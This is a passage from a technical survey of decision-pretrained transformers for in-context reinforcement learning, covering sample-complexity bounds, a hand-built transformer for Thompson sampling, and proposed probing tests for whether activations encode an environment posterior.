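A second inequality shows that, if each reward lies between −1 and 1, the model's expected total reward differs from that of Thompson sampling by at most the same expression with $T^2$ in place of $T$. The extra factor of $T$ appears because one wrong action can change every later context.

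These bounds are loose at realistic sizes. Lin and colleagues trained networks with eight layers, four heads and vectors of 32 numbers, so $L^2MD^2$ is 262,144, on 100,000 trajectories of 200 rounds. Unless the unspecified constants are tiny, the bound on the reward gap is far larger than any gap that could occur. The bound describes how the error shrinks with more data, but it gives no useful guarantee for these particular models.

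### What uniform data costs

The remaining term, the *distribution ratio* $\mathcal{R}$, measures how much the source of the training contexts can matter when data are limited. It compares the target's action probabilities with those of the source algorithm, over the trajectories that the target produces:

$$\mathcal{R} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{target}}\left[\prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{P_{\text{target}}(a_t \mid D_{t-1}, s_t)}{P_{\text{source}}(a_t \mid D_{t-1}, s_t)}\right].$$

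It equals 1 when the source and the target are the same algorithm, as in algorithm distillation.

Take a target that plays two arms with fixed probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, and a source that plays each arm half the time. Each round multiplies the ratio by

$$0.9 \times \frac{0.9}{0.5} + 0.1 \times \frac{0.1}{0.5} = 1.64.$$

After 20 rounds the ratio is $1.64^{20}$, or about 20,000. After 200 rounds it is about $10^{43}$.

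The number of trajectories needed for a given guarantee is proportional to $\mathcal{R}$, so 20 rounds of uniform data require 20,000 times as many trajectories as data from the target itself would. Even if $c$ and the logarithm both equal 1 and the realisability error is zero, the reward bound drops below the largest possible gap, 40, only after more than 100 trajectories with data from the target ($\mathcal{R} = 1$) and about two million with uniform data.

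The reason is that uniform data contain few contexts like those the target produces. The target pulls arm 1 at least 18 times in 20 rounds in about two thirds of its runs, while only about one uniform trajectory in 5,000 pulls it that often. The bound has to allow for a network that is wrong in all such contexts.

Thompson sampling's action probabilities change as evidence accumulates. With two arms and no evidence, its factor per round is 1. As its posterior concentrates on the best arm, the factor approaches 2, or 5 in a five-armed bandit. The ratio can therefore still grow exponentially with the number of rounds.

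Mixing some trajectories from the target into the data removes the problem. If half of the trajectories come from the target, every trajectory is at least half as probable in the data as under the target, and $\mathcal{R}$ is at most 2. But for a DPT the target is Thompson sampling, and avoiding the computation it requires was part of the reason for training a DPT. Lin and colleagues also suggest using other low-regret algorithms that resemble the target.

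They tested the effect on five-armed bandits with rewards of 0 or 1. Thompson sampling generated 0, 10, 50 or 100 percent of the training trajectories, and uniform play generated the rest. Regret rose with the ratio, as the theorem suggests. Yet even the model trained only on uniform play stayed close to Thompson sampling for about the first 30 rounds, where the worst-case ratio is already extremely large. The network evidently generalizes from the contexts in its data to more lopsided ones, which the bound does not account for.

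### Labels estimated from the trajectory

Lin and colleagues also analyze *approximate DPT*, in which the expert doesn't know the environment and estimates the optimal action from the whole trajectory. The network still has to predict this estimate from each shorter history.

This works if the expert draws the label from the action posterior at the end of the trajectory. In the example with environments A and B, suppose that every training trajectory consists of two pulls of arm 1, and the first pull succeeds. The probability that arm 1 is best is now 0.8. The second pull succeeds with probability 0.68, which raises that probability to 16/17, and fails with probability 0.32, which lowers it to 0.5. Averaged over the two outcomes, the expert's label is arm 1 with probability

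$$0.68 \times \tfrac{16}{17} + 0.32 \times 0.5 = 0.8.$$

So a network that sees only the first pull learns the correct action posterior, although no label came from anyone who knew the environment.

An expert that always labels the trajectory with its best guess would give a different result, choosing arm 1 whenever the second pull succeeds and half the time when the arms tie, for a total probability of 0.84. A network trained on these labels would learn to be overconfident. The discrepancy disappears when trajectories are long enough to identify the best arm almost every time.

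Proposition 7 turns this into a bound. Let $\varepsilon_{\text{approx}}$ be an upper bound on the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, at every round, between the expert's label distribution and the action posterior given the full trajectory. The reward bound has the same form as before, with $\sqrt{\varepsilon_{\text{approx}}}$ added inside the brackets. Better labels remove this term, but more trajectories do not.

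### Thompson sampling with hand-set weights

The construction is for linear bandits, where an arm with feature vector $a$ pays $a \cdot w$ on average and the weights $w$ are hidden. The set of arms on offer may change from round to round. Each hidden weight has a Gaussian prior with mean 0 and variance $\lambda$, and the noise is Gaussian with variance $\sigma^2$. The posterior over $w$ is then also Gaussian. With

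$$G_t = \frac{\sigma^2}{\lambda}I + \sum_{j<t} a_j a_j^\top, \qquad \mu_t = G_t^{-1}\sum_{j<t} a_j r_j,$$

its mean is $\mu_t$ and its covariance matrix is $\sigma^2G_t^{-1}$.

For example, suppose two arms have features (1, 0) and (0, 1), and both variances are 1. The agent has pulled arm 1 three times for a total reward of 2.4 and has never pulled arm 2. Then $G_t$ has 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The two arms' average rewards have posterior means 0.6 and 0 and posterior variances 0.25 and 1. Arm 1 is better with probability 0.70, so Thompson sampling pulls it with that probability.

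Lin and colleagues' transformer uses two tokens per round. The first holds the features of all available arms, and the second holds the chosen arm and its reward. The model does the computation for round $t$ in the first token's vector, which has spare room for intermediate results.

The first step is to compute the posterior mean $\mu_t$. An attention layer can't invert $G_t$ directly, but $\mu_t$ is also the solution of a ridge regression, which minimizes the squared errors in predicting past rewards plus a penalty on large weights. Gradient descent solves this problem by repeatedly correcting a guess $\hat w$, and one attention layer can perform one correction. The attention score between the current token and the token for past round $j$ is the prediction error, $a_j \cdot \hat w - r_j$, and the value is $a_j$ times a small negative step size. The layer multiplies each score by its value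 and sums over the past rounds, which moves $\hat w$ in the direction that reduces the errors.

The attention in this construction uses a ReLU, which sets negative match scores to zero, instead of the softmax common in practice. Because prediction errors can be positive or negative, the transformer needs two heads with opposite signs to recover them all. A third head handles the penalty.

Plain gradient descent would need a number of layers roughly proportional to $T$. Accelerated gradient descent, which carries over part of the previous correction as momentum, needs only about $\sqrt{T}$ layers. A feed-forward network in each layer and one more head are enough to add the momentum.

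**Steps 2 and 3** handle the uncertainty in each arm's average reward, whose posterior standard deviation is the length of the vector $\sigma G_t^{-1/2}a$. The transformer first computes $G_t^{1/2}a$ for each arm and then multiplies it by $G_t^{-1}$, again using accelerated gradient descent.

The square root comes from a *Padé approximation*, which replaces it with a sum of fractions:

$$\sqrt{1+x} \approx 1 + \sum_j \frac{p_j\,x}{1+q_j\,x}.$$

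The coefficients $p_j$ and $q_j$ are fixed in advance. For $\sqrt{4}$, where $x = 3$, one fraction gives 1.857, two give 1.984 and three give 1.998. When the input is a matrix, each fraction involves a matrix inverse, so each needs its own run of gradient descent. The transformer does these runs in parallel, in different heads. It needs about $T^{1/4}$ fractions, so its width must grow with the number of rounds.

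**Step 4: the action probabilities.** A final feed-forward network takes the means and the vectors from step 3 and outputs, for each arm, the log-probability that it is the best. Softmax turns these into action probabilities. Lin and colleagues assume that a network with some number $M_0$ of hidden units per arm can approximate this function well enough, and they leave $M_0$ in their bounds. They also assume that the feature vectors of any two available arms differ by at least a fixed amount.

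Up to constants and logarithmic factors, the complete transformer for $m$ arms has $\sqrt{T}$ layers, $mT^{1/4}$ heads per layer and vectors of $mT^{1/4}d$ numbers. With high probability, it gives every arm in every round a log-probability at most $\varepsilon$ below the one Thompson sampling gives. Smaller $\varepsilon$ requires a larger network.

Theorem 11 combines this construction with the finite-data bound. The regret of a DPT trained on these bandits is at most about $d\sqrt{T}$, as for Thompson sampling, plus an imitation error that shrinks with $n$. To keep the imitation error from dominating, $n$ has to grow at least as fast as $\mathcal{R}\,T^{4.75}$. Doubling the number of rounds would therefore require about 27 times as many trajectories, even if the ratio $\mathcal{R}$ stayed the same.

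### What the activations hold at each stage

The appendix lists the contents of the working vector after each step. In the example with two arms, they would be as follows.

| After | New contents of the vector | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | Posterior mean of the hidden weights, $\mu_t$ | (0.6, 0) |
| Step 2 | $G_t^{1/2}a$ for each arm | (2, 0) and (0, 1) |
| Step 3 | Posterior mean of each arm's average reward | 0.6 and 0 |
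| | $\sigma G_t^{-1/2}a$ for each arm | (0.5, 0) and (0, 1) |
| Step 4 | Log-probability that each arm is the best | −0.35 and −1.22 |

An environment is one setting of the hidden weights, so the Gaussian over those weights is the environment posterior. After step 1, the vector holds the full mean of this posterior, but it only ever holds what the covariance matrix implies for the arms on offer, never the whole matrix. After step 3, the length of each arm's vector is the standard deviation of that arm's average reward, and the dot product of two such vectors is the covariance of the two arms' average rewards. Step 4 reduces this information to the action posterior.

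The transformer calculates the action probabilities directly, without sampling an environment. The only random step is drawing the action from those probabilities.

Lin and colleagues also built a transformer for LinUCB, the algorithm that adds an uncertainty bonus to each arm's estimated reward. It computes a ridge estimate in the same way as the Thompson sampling transformer, then computes $\sqrt{a^\top G_t^{-1}a}$ for each arm. If the ridge penalty is $\sigma^2/\lambda$, these quantities are the posterior mean and, up to a constant factor, the posterior standard deviation. An algorithm that does not sample from a posterior can therefore use the same internal quantities. The two transformers differ only in the last stage, where the Thompson sampling transformer computes the probability that each arm is best and the LinUCB transformer adds a bonus.

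### What a transformer can express and what training finds

The construction shows that suitable weights exist, but training might arrive at entirely different ones. Theorem 6 doesn't rule this out. It assumes that training finds the most likely weights and bounds only the error in their outputs, so any other weights with the same outputs would satisfy the same bound.

The size of the construction is one reason to doubt that small trained networks resemble it. With 200 rounds, five features, arms of length at most 1, and prior and noise variances of 1, the formula for step 1 gives a depth of about 1,070 layers to bring the posterior mean within 0.01 of its correct value with 95 percent probability. Plain gradient descent would take nearly 20,000 layers, while the trained networks had eight. The formula's depth is sufficient in the worst case, so a much shallower network might still do well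 on typical contexts, but it would have to use a shorter method. In an ordinary multi-armed bandit, for example, $G_t$ is diagonal, so dividing each arm's total reward by a slightly increased pull count gives the posterior mean without any gradient descent.

The experiments don't test the construction directly. Lin and colleagues trained their DPTs on five-armed bandits with rewards of 0 or 1, while the construction is for Gaussian rewards and Gaussian hidden weights. For linear bandits, they trained a network by algorithm distillation to imitate LinUCB, and it did about as well as LinUCB and better than a Thompson sampling baseline with a mismatched prior.

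The DPT experiment improves on the earlier evidence about behavior. Unlike in Lee and colleagues' bandits, Thompson sampling did worse than UCB over 200 rounds. The DPT's regret followed that of Thompson sampling, as did its average loss per round over time. This makes it unlikely that the model had learned a better exploration rule, although these results are averages and not comparisons of action probabilities.

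In early experiments, the trained transformers generalized poorly to shifted reward distributions and to runs longer than those in training. The failure on longer runs is consistent with the construction, which fixes the number of layers for a given $T$. The failure on shifted rewards is harder to interpret, because even a perfect copy of the construction would keep using the original prior and noise level. Lin and colleagues leave open which algorithm the trained models use.

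For Markov decision processes, the paper builds a transformer that implements UCB-VI instead of posterior sampling. UCB-VI plans with estimated rewards and transitions and adds a bonus for rarely tried actions. The training method in this case is algorithm distillation, so the labels come from UCB-VI instead of from optimal policies. The transformer has $2H+8$ layers for episodes of $H$ steps, and the length of its vectors grows in proportion to $HS^2m$ for $S$ states and $m$ actions. A problem the size of Dark Room, with 100 states, five actions and 100 steps, would need 208 layers and vectors with a length on the order of five million.

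### A policy-improvement method that training can find

Liang and Lai (2026), in *Transformers Provably Implement In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Policy Improvement*, prove something about training itself, but for a different algorithm. They study SARSA, which learns how much future reward to expect from each action in each state. Its estimate is $w \cdot \phi(s,a)$, where $\phi(s,a)$ is a list of features and $w$ a list of adjustable weights. After $n$ steps of experience, one update changes the weights to

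$$w + \frac{\alpha}{n}\sum_{i=0}^{n-1}\big[r_{i+1} + \gamma\, w\cdot\phi(s_{i+1},a_{i+1}) - w\cdot\phi(s_i,a_i)\big]\,\phi(s_i,a_i).$$

The step size is $\alpha$, and $\gamma$ discounts later rewards. The square brackets contain the difference between the value the agent expected and the value estimated from the next reward and action.

A single attention head can compute this update exactly if its match scores are linear, with neither ReLU nor softmax. The method is similar to the gradient step in the bandit construction. The score is the error in brackets, and it multiplies $\alpha\,\phi(s_i,a_i)$. The input includes the current weights, and the output is the updated weights. A separate procedure uses the updated weights to choose actions, collects more experience, and feeds the weights and the new experience back in. Liang and Lai give a similar construction for actor-critic, which updates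 a value estimate and a policy together.

They then train the head to reproduce SARSA's updates. They prove that gradient descent with infinitesimal steps converges exponentially fast to a correct solution if the head's parameters start close enough to one and the training environments are varied enough. To their knowledge, this is the first convergence guarantee for in-context reinforcement learning.

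The result doesn't carry over to a DPT. The training labels are updated weights, not optimal actions, and the weights are a single best estimate with no measure of uncertainty. Exploration comes from random actions added outside the network. Nothing in the setup would lead the head to represent a posterior.

The experiments show that a trained network can closely match a construction in a simple enough case. Liang and Lai trained a network on 5,000 random decision processes with nine states and four actions, starting from small random values in the parts of the weight matrices that matter. The learned matrices had the predicted structure, with a cosine similarity of 1.000 to the theoretical ones. On 100 new decision processes, the network's returns closely tracked those of the original algorithms.

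That match depended on the architecture and the input. With ReLU attention, a network with two heads matched SARSA but one with a single head did not, as one would expect if representing both positive and negative errors takes two heads. A single softmax head did not match SARSA either. For actor-critic, the input normally includes a precomputed term for how each action's probability changes with the policy's parameters. Given only the raw features, the transformer no longer learned the exact policy update.

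## What the theory predicts about a model's internals, and what it leaves open

Lee and colleagues proved a result about a DPT's actions, not its activations. Some facts about the activations still follow, because the activations have to produce those actions. The papers on DPTs state few of these facts, and the rest are inferences from the theorem and the architecture.

### What an exact fit forces

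A DPT's last step multiplies a vector by a matrix to get one number per action, called a *logit*. Softmax then turns the logits into probabilities. If those probabilities equal the action posterior, then

$$\text{logit}_a = \log P(a \mid D) + \text{constant},$$

with the same constant for every action. The difference between two logits is therefore the log-odds of one action against the other. In the bandit with environments A and B, the logit of arm 1 must exceed that of arm 2 by log 4, or 1.39, times the number of successes minus failures on arm 1.

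A linear probe on the final vector will always recover the action posterior in a well-fitted DPT, because the output matrix is already such a probe. If A and B are the only environments, the probe will also recover the environment posterior, because "arm 1 is best" and "the environment is A" are the same event. This result would show only that the outputs are correct, though it could be mistaken for evidence of an internal belief about the environment.

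An exact fit also means that contexts with equal sufficient statistics give equal outputs. Chen and colleagues state this condition as a proposition and test it on trained models. The vectors behind the outputs can still differ. Lee and colleagues' network for five-armed bandits uses vectors of 32 numbers. Adding a constant to all five logits doesn't change the softmax output, so the output depends on at most four directions in the final vector. If two contexts list the same pulls in a different order, their final vectors could differ in the other 28 directions and still give identical probabilities.

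The theorem doesn't require the environment posterior to appear in the activations. Chen and colleagues say their definition of a posterior sampler is behavioural and doesn't require the transformer to infer a hidden parameter or maintain an explicit posterior. Lee and colleagues likewise describe the DPT as learning a distribution over optimal actions, "shortcutting the PS procedure".

In Dark Room, the required output is much smaller than the full environment posterior. The agent has five actions, so the action posterior at one query state has four independent numbers, while a posterior over the 80 training goals has 79. The network's vectors hold only 32 numbers each, so no linear probe could recover every posterior over goals exactly from a single vector. If this DPT holds the full environment posterior, it must store it in a nonlinear code or spread it over several tokens.

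In Dark Room, a researcher could recover the whole environment posterior by querying an ideal DPT at every cell. Staying put is optimal only at the goal, so the probability the model assigns to "stay" at a cell is the probability that the goal is there. But each output comes from a separate run of the network, and no single run has to contain more than its own four numbers.

### A third environment

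Adding a third environment to the small bandit separates the two posteriors. In environment C, arm 1 gives a reward with probability 0.8, as in A, but arm 2 does so with probability only 0.1, so arm 1 is best in both A and C.

One belief could give A, B and C probabilities of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4, while another gives them 0.8, 0.2 and 0. Both imply a 0.8 probability that arm 1 is best, so an ideal DPT would give the same output for either. But the probability that arm 2 gives a reward is 0.34 under the first belief and 0.50 under the second.

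Now suppose the agent pulls arm 2 and it pays. Under the first belief, the probability that arm 1 is best becomes

$$\frac{0.4 \times 0.5 + 0.4 \times 0.1}{0.4 \times 0.5 + 0.2 \times 0.5 + 0.4 \times 0.1} = \frac{0.24}{0.34} \approx 0.71.$$

Under the second belief it stays at 0.80, because the success was equally likely under A and B. So the action posterior before the pull isn't enough to compute the one after it.

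These round numbers are for illustration, since no finite record of rewards would rule out C completely. But the same thing happens with contexts that a single network could receive. Suppose the prior is 0.05 for A, 0.20 for B and 0.75 for C. With an empty context, arm 1 is best with probability 0.8. After one success on each arm, the posterior is 0.2 for A, 0.2 for B and 0.6 for C, so arm 1 is again best with probability 0.8. Adding a success on arm 2 lowers that probability to 0.50 for the empty context and 0.62 for the other.

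### Recurrent memory and rereading

A recurrent network reads its input one step at a time and carries forward a memory of fixed size. At each step it computes

$$m_t = g(m_{t-1}, x_t), \qquad \text{output}_t = f(m_t),$$

where $x_t$ is the new observation. If two histories led to the same memory, then the same next observation would lead to the same output. In the example, the outputs after a success on arm 2 have to differ, so the memories before it must differ too. A recurrent network that gives correct outputs throughout must therefore keep track of the balance between A and C, even while that balance has no effect on its current output.

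The network could store this as counts of successes and failures, or in any other code that distinguishes the relevant histories, rather than as probabilities. It also doesn't have to distinguish environments that never call for different actions. If every context contained only pulls of arm 1, A and C would produce the same rewards and have the same best arm, so the network could merge them without making its predictions worse.

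In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) proved quantitative results of this kind for agents that are good but not perfect. The proofs turn predictions into bets between two incompatible outcomes. Suppose one outcome has probability 0.8 and the agent bets on the other with probability $w$. Its success rate is then lower than the best possible rate by a fraction $0.75w$, so if the shortfall is at most 5 percent, the agent bets on the less likely outcome less than 7 percent of the time.

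The same arithmetic limits what the agent can forget. Suppose two histories are equally common, the better bet after one is the opposite of the better bet after the other, and each better bet wins with probability 0.8. An agent with the same memory after both histories would have to bet the same way after both, and its average shortfall would be 37.5 percent however it bet. Any agent with a smaller average shortfall must have different memories after the two histories. Nayebi adds that no such theorem can show that an agent must distinguish internal states that its goals never test.

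These results don't carry over directly to a DPT. The bets are about future observations, while a DPT is trained only to predict the best action. More importantly, a transformer keeps the entire context as input, so its "memory" in Nayebi's sense already distinguishes every history without the network having to summarize anything.

According to *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (2026), recurrent networks filter information as it arrives, while transformers keep the whole history and often postpone selecting what matters until they need it. A recurrent network can't recover what it fails to store, and *Supervising Recurrent Vision Transformers from Bottlenecked Context* (2026) argues that this makes learning its compression scheme harder than training a transformer with access to the full history.

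In a DPT, the final vector after one observation can therefore hold only the logits. When the next observation arrives, the model can attend to the earlier tokens from the new position and recompute the counts. In the example with prior 0.05, 0.20 and 0.75, the final vectors for the empty context and for one success on each arm could be identical, and the outputs after the next observation could still differ as they should.

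It is even possible to compute the right answer without ever having the full environment posterior in one vector. Let $k$ be the number of successes minus failures on arm 1, and let $s$ and $f$ be the successes and failures on arm 2. With the same prior, the log-odds of arm 1 against arm 2 are

$$k\log 4 + \log\left(0.25 + 3.75 \times 0.2^{s} \times 1.8^{f}\right).$$

A hypothetical model could produce exactly correct outputs in two steps. An early layer computes the second term, writes it into the direction that determines arm 1's logit, and erases its intermediate results. A later attention head then adds the first term in the same direction. Before that head acts, the vector at the last token encodes how A compares with C, but not how either compares with B. Afterwards, it encodes the probability of B, but not how the remaining probability is divided between A and C.

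In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) define a *belief state* as a summary of the past that is as good as the full past for predicting the future. They argue that ordinary next-token training puts no pressure on a transformer to form such a summary, because attention can look up old tokens at any time. *The Belief State Transformer* (2024) states formally that a next-token predictor can match its training distribution even when the vector it passes to the output layer is not a belief state.

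Teoh and colleagues also propose a way to restore the pressure to form a belief state. During training, a small additional network predicts the transformer's next final vector from its current final vector and the next token. They prove that if the transformer predicts every next token correctly and the small network predicts every next vector correctly, the final vector must be a belief state. *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) uses the same extra loss in a language model for the same reason.

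An ordinary DPT isn't trained with this loss, but adding it would make the recurrent argument apply again. If two contexts had the same final vector but needed different outputs after a success on arm 2, the small network would receive identical inputs and couldn't predict both next vectors. A DPT that met both conditions would therefore need different final vectors for A and C.

A transformer may form a summary even though it doesn't need one. *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024) reports that transformers trained on next-token prediction carry belief states in a linearly readable form, and calls this a non-trivial empirical finding. Whether DPTs form such a summary also has to be measured.

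### Correct behaviour with untidy memories

Experiments on recurrent agents show that even a network that has to summarize its history need not do so the way a Bayesian would. Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, trained recurrent networks on prediction problems and on 20-round two-armed bandits. For each problem, they compared the network with the optimal Bayesian agent, whose memory holds only a sufficient statistic. The two behaved almost identically.

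To compare the memories, they trained one map from the network's memory states to the Bayesian agent's states and another in the opposite direction. They then checked how closely the translated states matched the real ones and whether both produced the same outputs. Translating the network's states into Bayesian ones preserved the outputs, but the reverse translation sometimes did not.

Mikulik and colleagues think the network keeps more distinctions than it needs. For instance, heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads lead to the same state in the Bayesian agent but may lead to different states in the network. One Bayesian state then corresponds to several network states, and no map can translate it correctly into all of them. Training did not reward merging the extra states.

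*Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation* (Kuo, Dabney and colleagues, 2025) applied the same two-way comparison to a wider range of problems. Agents trained only on reward often behaved optimally even though their memories matched the Bayesian ones poorly. The match was closer in agents that also had to predict upcoming observations and rewards through a narrow internal layer, even when both kinds of agent behaved optimally.

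The two-way comparison doesn't transfer neatly to a DPT because it requires a memory state that each new observation updates. A transformer doesn't compute the final vector at one token from the final vector at the previous token. Researchers can compare a DPT's vectors with Bayesian beliefs one context at a time, but they need other methods to find out whether the network uses those beliefs.

### When the random draw happens

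The way Lee and colleagues deploy a DPT implies that the model does not contain a drawn environment, even though posterior sampling starts by drawing one.

A trained DPT is deterministic, so the same context and query state always give the same activations. A separate procedure then randomly samples an action from the output probabilities. If arm 1 has probability 0.8, no probe of the activations can predict the sampled arm with better than 80 percent accuracy. A program that carried out Thompson sampling literally would draw A, B or C before choosing an arm, so its internal state would reveal the choice in advance.

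The same holds for the modified DPT in the theorem, which stays consistent only by conditioning on the list of its earlier actions. In Dark Room, suppose this model has taken two steps down from the top corner. Because the training labels always move vertically first, those steps rule out the goals in the first two rows but leave most of the others possible. A posterior sampler has already sampled one goal by then. The modified model needs only the probabilities of the goals that fit its actions so far. The ordinary DPT doesn't receive the list of those actions.

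Failing to find a single sampled goal in the activations would therefore not be evidence against the theorem. An experiment would need to look for a distribution instead.

### Two readings of the theorem

The theorem is compatible with two readings of what a DPT computes when it "performs posterior sampling". On the strong reading, the network uses the context to compute a posterior over environments, then adds up, for each action, the probabilities of the environments in which that action is best. On the amortised reading, the network maps the context straight to action probabilities. "Amortised" means that the work of inference is done once, in training, instead of at every decision.

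The example with A and B can't separate the two readings, because a network that adds 1.39 to a running total for each success on arm 1 and subtracts 1.39 for each failure is computing both the log-odds of A and the log-odds of arm 1. With environment C included, a network that infers the environment should represent the balance between A and C as well as the probability of B, while a network that maps evidence directly to actions need not.

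Some cases fall between the two readings. The hand-built transformer of Lin and colleagues is close to the strong reading, although it holds only part of the posterior over the hidden weights. A network that stores only pull counts and reward sums is closer to the amortised reading. These statistics determine the posterior only when combined with the prior, which the network might not use until the last step, when it turns the statistics into actions.

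The closest experiment so far is in *Does learning the right latent variables necessarily improve in-context learning?* (2024), which did not study DPTs. Mittal, Elmoznino and colleagues trained two kinds of transformer on regression, classification and several reasoning problems. In each problem, a hidden variable, such as the weights of a linear function, links the examples in the context. The *implicit* model was an ordinary transformer in which the query could attend to all the examples. The *explicit* model compressed the examples into one short vector, and a second network answered from only that vector and the query.

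On data like those in training, the two models did about equally well, with the implicit one slightly ahead. The explicit model had no general advantage on unfamiliar data either, so one couldn't tell from accuracy which route a model took. A linear probe recovered the hidden variable from the explicit model's short vector in most of the problems, and editing that vector changed the answers to match the new value of the hidden variable. Mittal and colleagues looked for a part of the implicit model where edits would have the same effect, but didn't find one.

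That negative result is weaker than it may appear, because an ordinary transformer can spread a variable over many layers and tokens, where a search could miss it. When Mittal and colleagues replaced the explicit model's second network with the true formula for the answer, the model did much better on unfamiliar data. It had inferred the right variable but had not learned to use it correctly, so finding a readable hidden variable doesn't guarantee that a model has learned the "solve" half of "infer, then solve".

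### Four tests, from weakest to strongest

No published protocol combines these considerations for DPTs, but they suggest four tests of increasing strength.

| Test | What success would show | What could explain failure |
|---|---|---|
| Decode the environment posterior with a linear probe, on held-out environments | The activations contain the posterior in a readable form | The posterior is at another layer, spread over tokens, in a nonlinear code, or absent |
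| Beat the same probe applied to raw counts, to an untrained network and to the action posterior | Training produced something beyond a tally of the evidence or a copy of the output | The network stores evidence without turning it into a belief |
| Repeat with contexts that leave several environments probable | The activations carry degrees of belief | The network only recognizes decisive observations |
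| Shift the decoded belief and compare the change in action with Bayes' rule | The network uses the belief to choose actions | The belief has no effect, or the edit missed the copy in use |

For the first test, "held-out" should mean that the probe has not seen contexts from those environments, though the DPT may have. An environment excluded from the DPT's training distribution has a posterior probability of zero whatever the evidence, so there would be nothing to decode. The probe's target should be the full set of probabilities, because a probe that identifies the true environment well may still get the probabilities wrong.

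The three comparisons in the second test rule out different shortcuts. Raw counts are a harder baseline to beat than they may seem. In the three-environment bandit, each success on arm 2 divides the odds of C against A by five and each failure multiplies them by 1.8, so the log-odds are a linear function of the counts. The same is true for any finite set of environments whose rewards belong to the exponential family, the class Chen and colleagues assume. This class includes 0-or-1 rewards and Gaussian rewards with known noise.

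A linear probe that recovers these log-odds may therefore have found only the counts. The probabilities are a better target because they are not linear in the counts. In Lee and colleagues' Gaussian bandits, each arm's posterior mean and variance would serve the same purpose. Mittal and colleagues included a related baseline, a linear probe on the concatenated raw examples, which did much worse than the probe on the short vector. But this baseline can't compute products or counts, so it is easier to beat than a probe on the sufficient statistic.

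Another way to distinguish counts from posteriors inside a model would be to train two DPTs on environments with different priors and give them the same contexts. The posteriors would then differ between the models even though the counts were the same. If a probe fitted to each model's own posterior predicts it better than the counts do in both models, the prior must have entered the computation before the layer the probe reads.

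An untrained network is a control for what the architecture does without training. In Mikulik and colleagues' bandit experiments, the memory states of untrained networks often matched the Bayesian states about as closely as those of trained networks. They suspected a "reservoir effect", in which a large random network maps almost every history to a different state and so preserves the evidence without any learning. The trained networks were clearly distinguishable from the untrained ones only when the comparison included outputs. Randomly initialized transformers may show a similar effect, since their nearly equal attention weights already average over the context.

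The comparison with the action posterior catches probes that merely recover the output. The most direct version probes for a quantity that the output doesn't determine, such as A's share of the combined probability of A and C. In the two contexts with equal outputs of 0.8, this share is 0.06 when the context is empty and 0.25 after one success on each arm. A probe with access only to the output probabilities would have to give the same answer for both. Decoding A's share still doesn't establish that the model represents the full posterior, since the hypothetical transformer described earlier has A's share in one layer and B's probability in another. A claim about the full posterior requires decoding both quantities at the same point.

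Different computations are harder to tell apart when the context leaves little uncertainty about the task. Once a Dark Room context contains a reward, the posterior puts all its probability on one cell, and a network that looks up where the reward occurred would give the same answer as Bayes' rule. Contexts without a reward are more informative. If the agent has visited 30 of the 80 training goals without finding a reward, each of the other 50 should have probability 0.02, and the visited ones should have zero. Long bandit contexts have the same weakness as rewarded Dark Room contexts, so the probe's accuracy on short or lopsided ones should be reported separately.

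Kuo and colleagues note that decoding measures only correlation, so the fourth test changes the activations. Suppose the probe reads 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4 for A, B and C. An edit that moves 0.2 from C to B should lower the probability of arm 1 from 0.8 to 0.6. A drop to 0.75 or 0.3 would be in the right direction but the wrong size, and would suggest that the edit changed only part of the belief or disturbed something else.

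A second edit, which moves all of C's probability to A, should leave the output at 0.8. This is a useful check because an edit near the output layer can change the action by altering the logits directly. If the second edit changes the current action, the probe's direction isn't a clean representation of the belief.

The second edit should change the model's belief after the next observation. If arm 2 then gives a reward, the probability of arm 1 should be 0.80 instead of 0.71. A recurrent network that relied on the edited memory would show this change. A transformer might recompute the belief from the original tokens and ignore the edit, even if it had used the edited belief for its previous output. If the edit had no later effect, that would show that the network doesn't carry the belief forward, but the network could still have had a belief.

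In Dark Room, if the network relies on a belief about the goal, editing that belief to move probability from one cell to another should change the action at every query state where the two goals require different moves, and at no others. But because the query state comes first in the input, the network could instead compute a separate summary for each query. An edit that works for one query state and fails for the rest would favour the amortised reading.

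All four tests compare the activations with the ideal posterior for the training distribution. A trained DPT may differ from that ideal, as the violations reported by Chen and colleagues suggest. A probe could then fail even though the network encodes a coherent belief, because that belief is based on a somewhat different prior. A researcher would need to measure the errors in the network's action probabilities on the same contexts before treating a poor fit in the activations as evidence that the network encodes no belief about the environment.

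## How the loss and the labels decide which summary of the posterior is learned

A DPT's output matches the action posterior because it is trained on optimal-action labels with cross-entropy loss. Training on the same labels with a different loss gives a different summary of the posterior, often one that involves no sampling. The choice of loss matters most when actions are numbers, such as a price or the torque on a robot's joint. A network can then output an action directly, and training can penalize its distance from the label.

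### Mean, median and full distribution

Suppose that, given some context, the best action is 0 with probability 0.6 and 1 with probability 0.4. A network that outputs the number $x$ has an expected squared error of

$$0.6\,x^2 + 0.4\,(1-x)^2,$$

which is lowest at the mean, $x = 0.4$. Its expected absolute error, $0.6\,|x| + 0.4\,|1-x|$, is lowest at the median, $x = 0$. Cross-entropy requires a probability for each action and is lowest at 0.6 and 0.4, so an agent that samples from the output picks 0 six times in ten.

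The mean may not be an optimal action in any environment. If 0 means passing an obstacle on the left and 1 means passing it on the right, with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4 of being the best action, the mean is 0.4, which hits the obstacle. The median is 0, which avoids it, but the median would also be 0 if the probability of 0 were 0.99. Neither the mean nor the median shows how uncertain the best action is.

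Wang, Pan and colleagues (2024) state the general rule in *Understanding the Training and Generalization of Pretrained Transformer for Sequential Decision Making*. The ideal network outputs the posterior mean of the optimal action under squared error, the posterior median under absolute error, and the full action posterior under cross-entropy.

They studied problems without state transitions: ordinary bandits, linear bandits, dynamic pricing and the newsvendor problem. In dynamic pricing, a seller sets a price each round and observes the demand. In the newsvendor problem, a seller decides how much to stock before learning the demand. For each problem, they chose a loss that puts an upper limit on regret. Near the best price, revenue falls with the square of the pricing error, so they used squared error for pricing. The newsvendor's costs grow in proportion to the stocking error, so they used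 absolute error for that problem. They also used absolute error for linear bandits, and cross-entropy for ordinary bandits.

### An average that never learns

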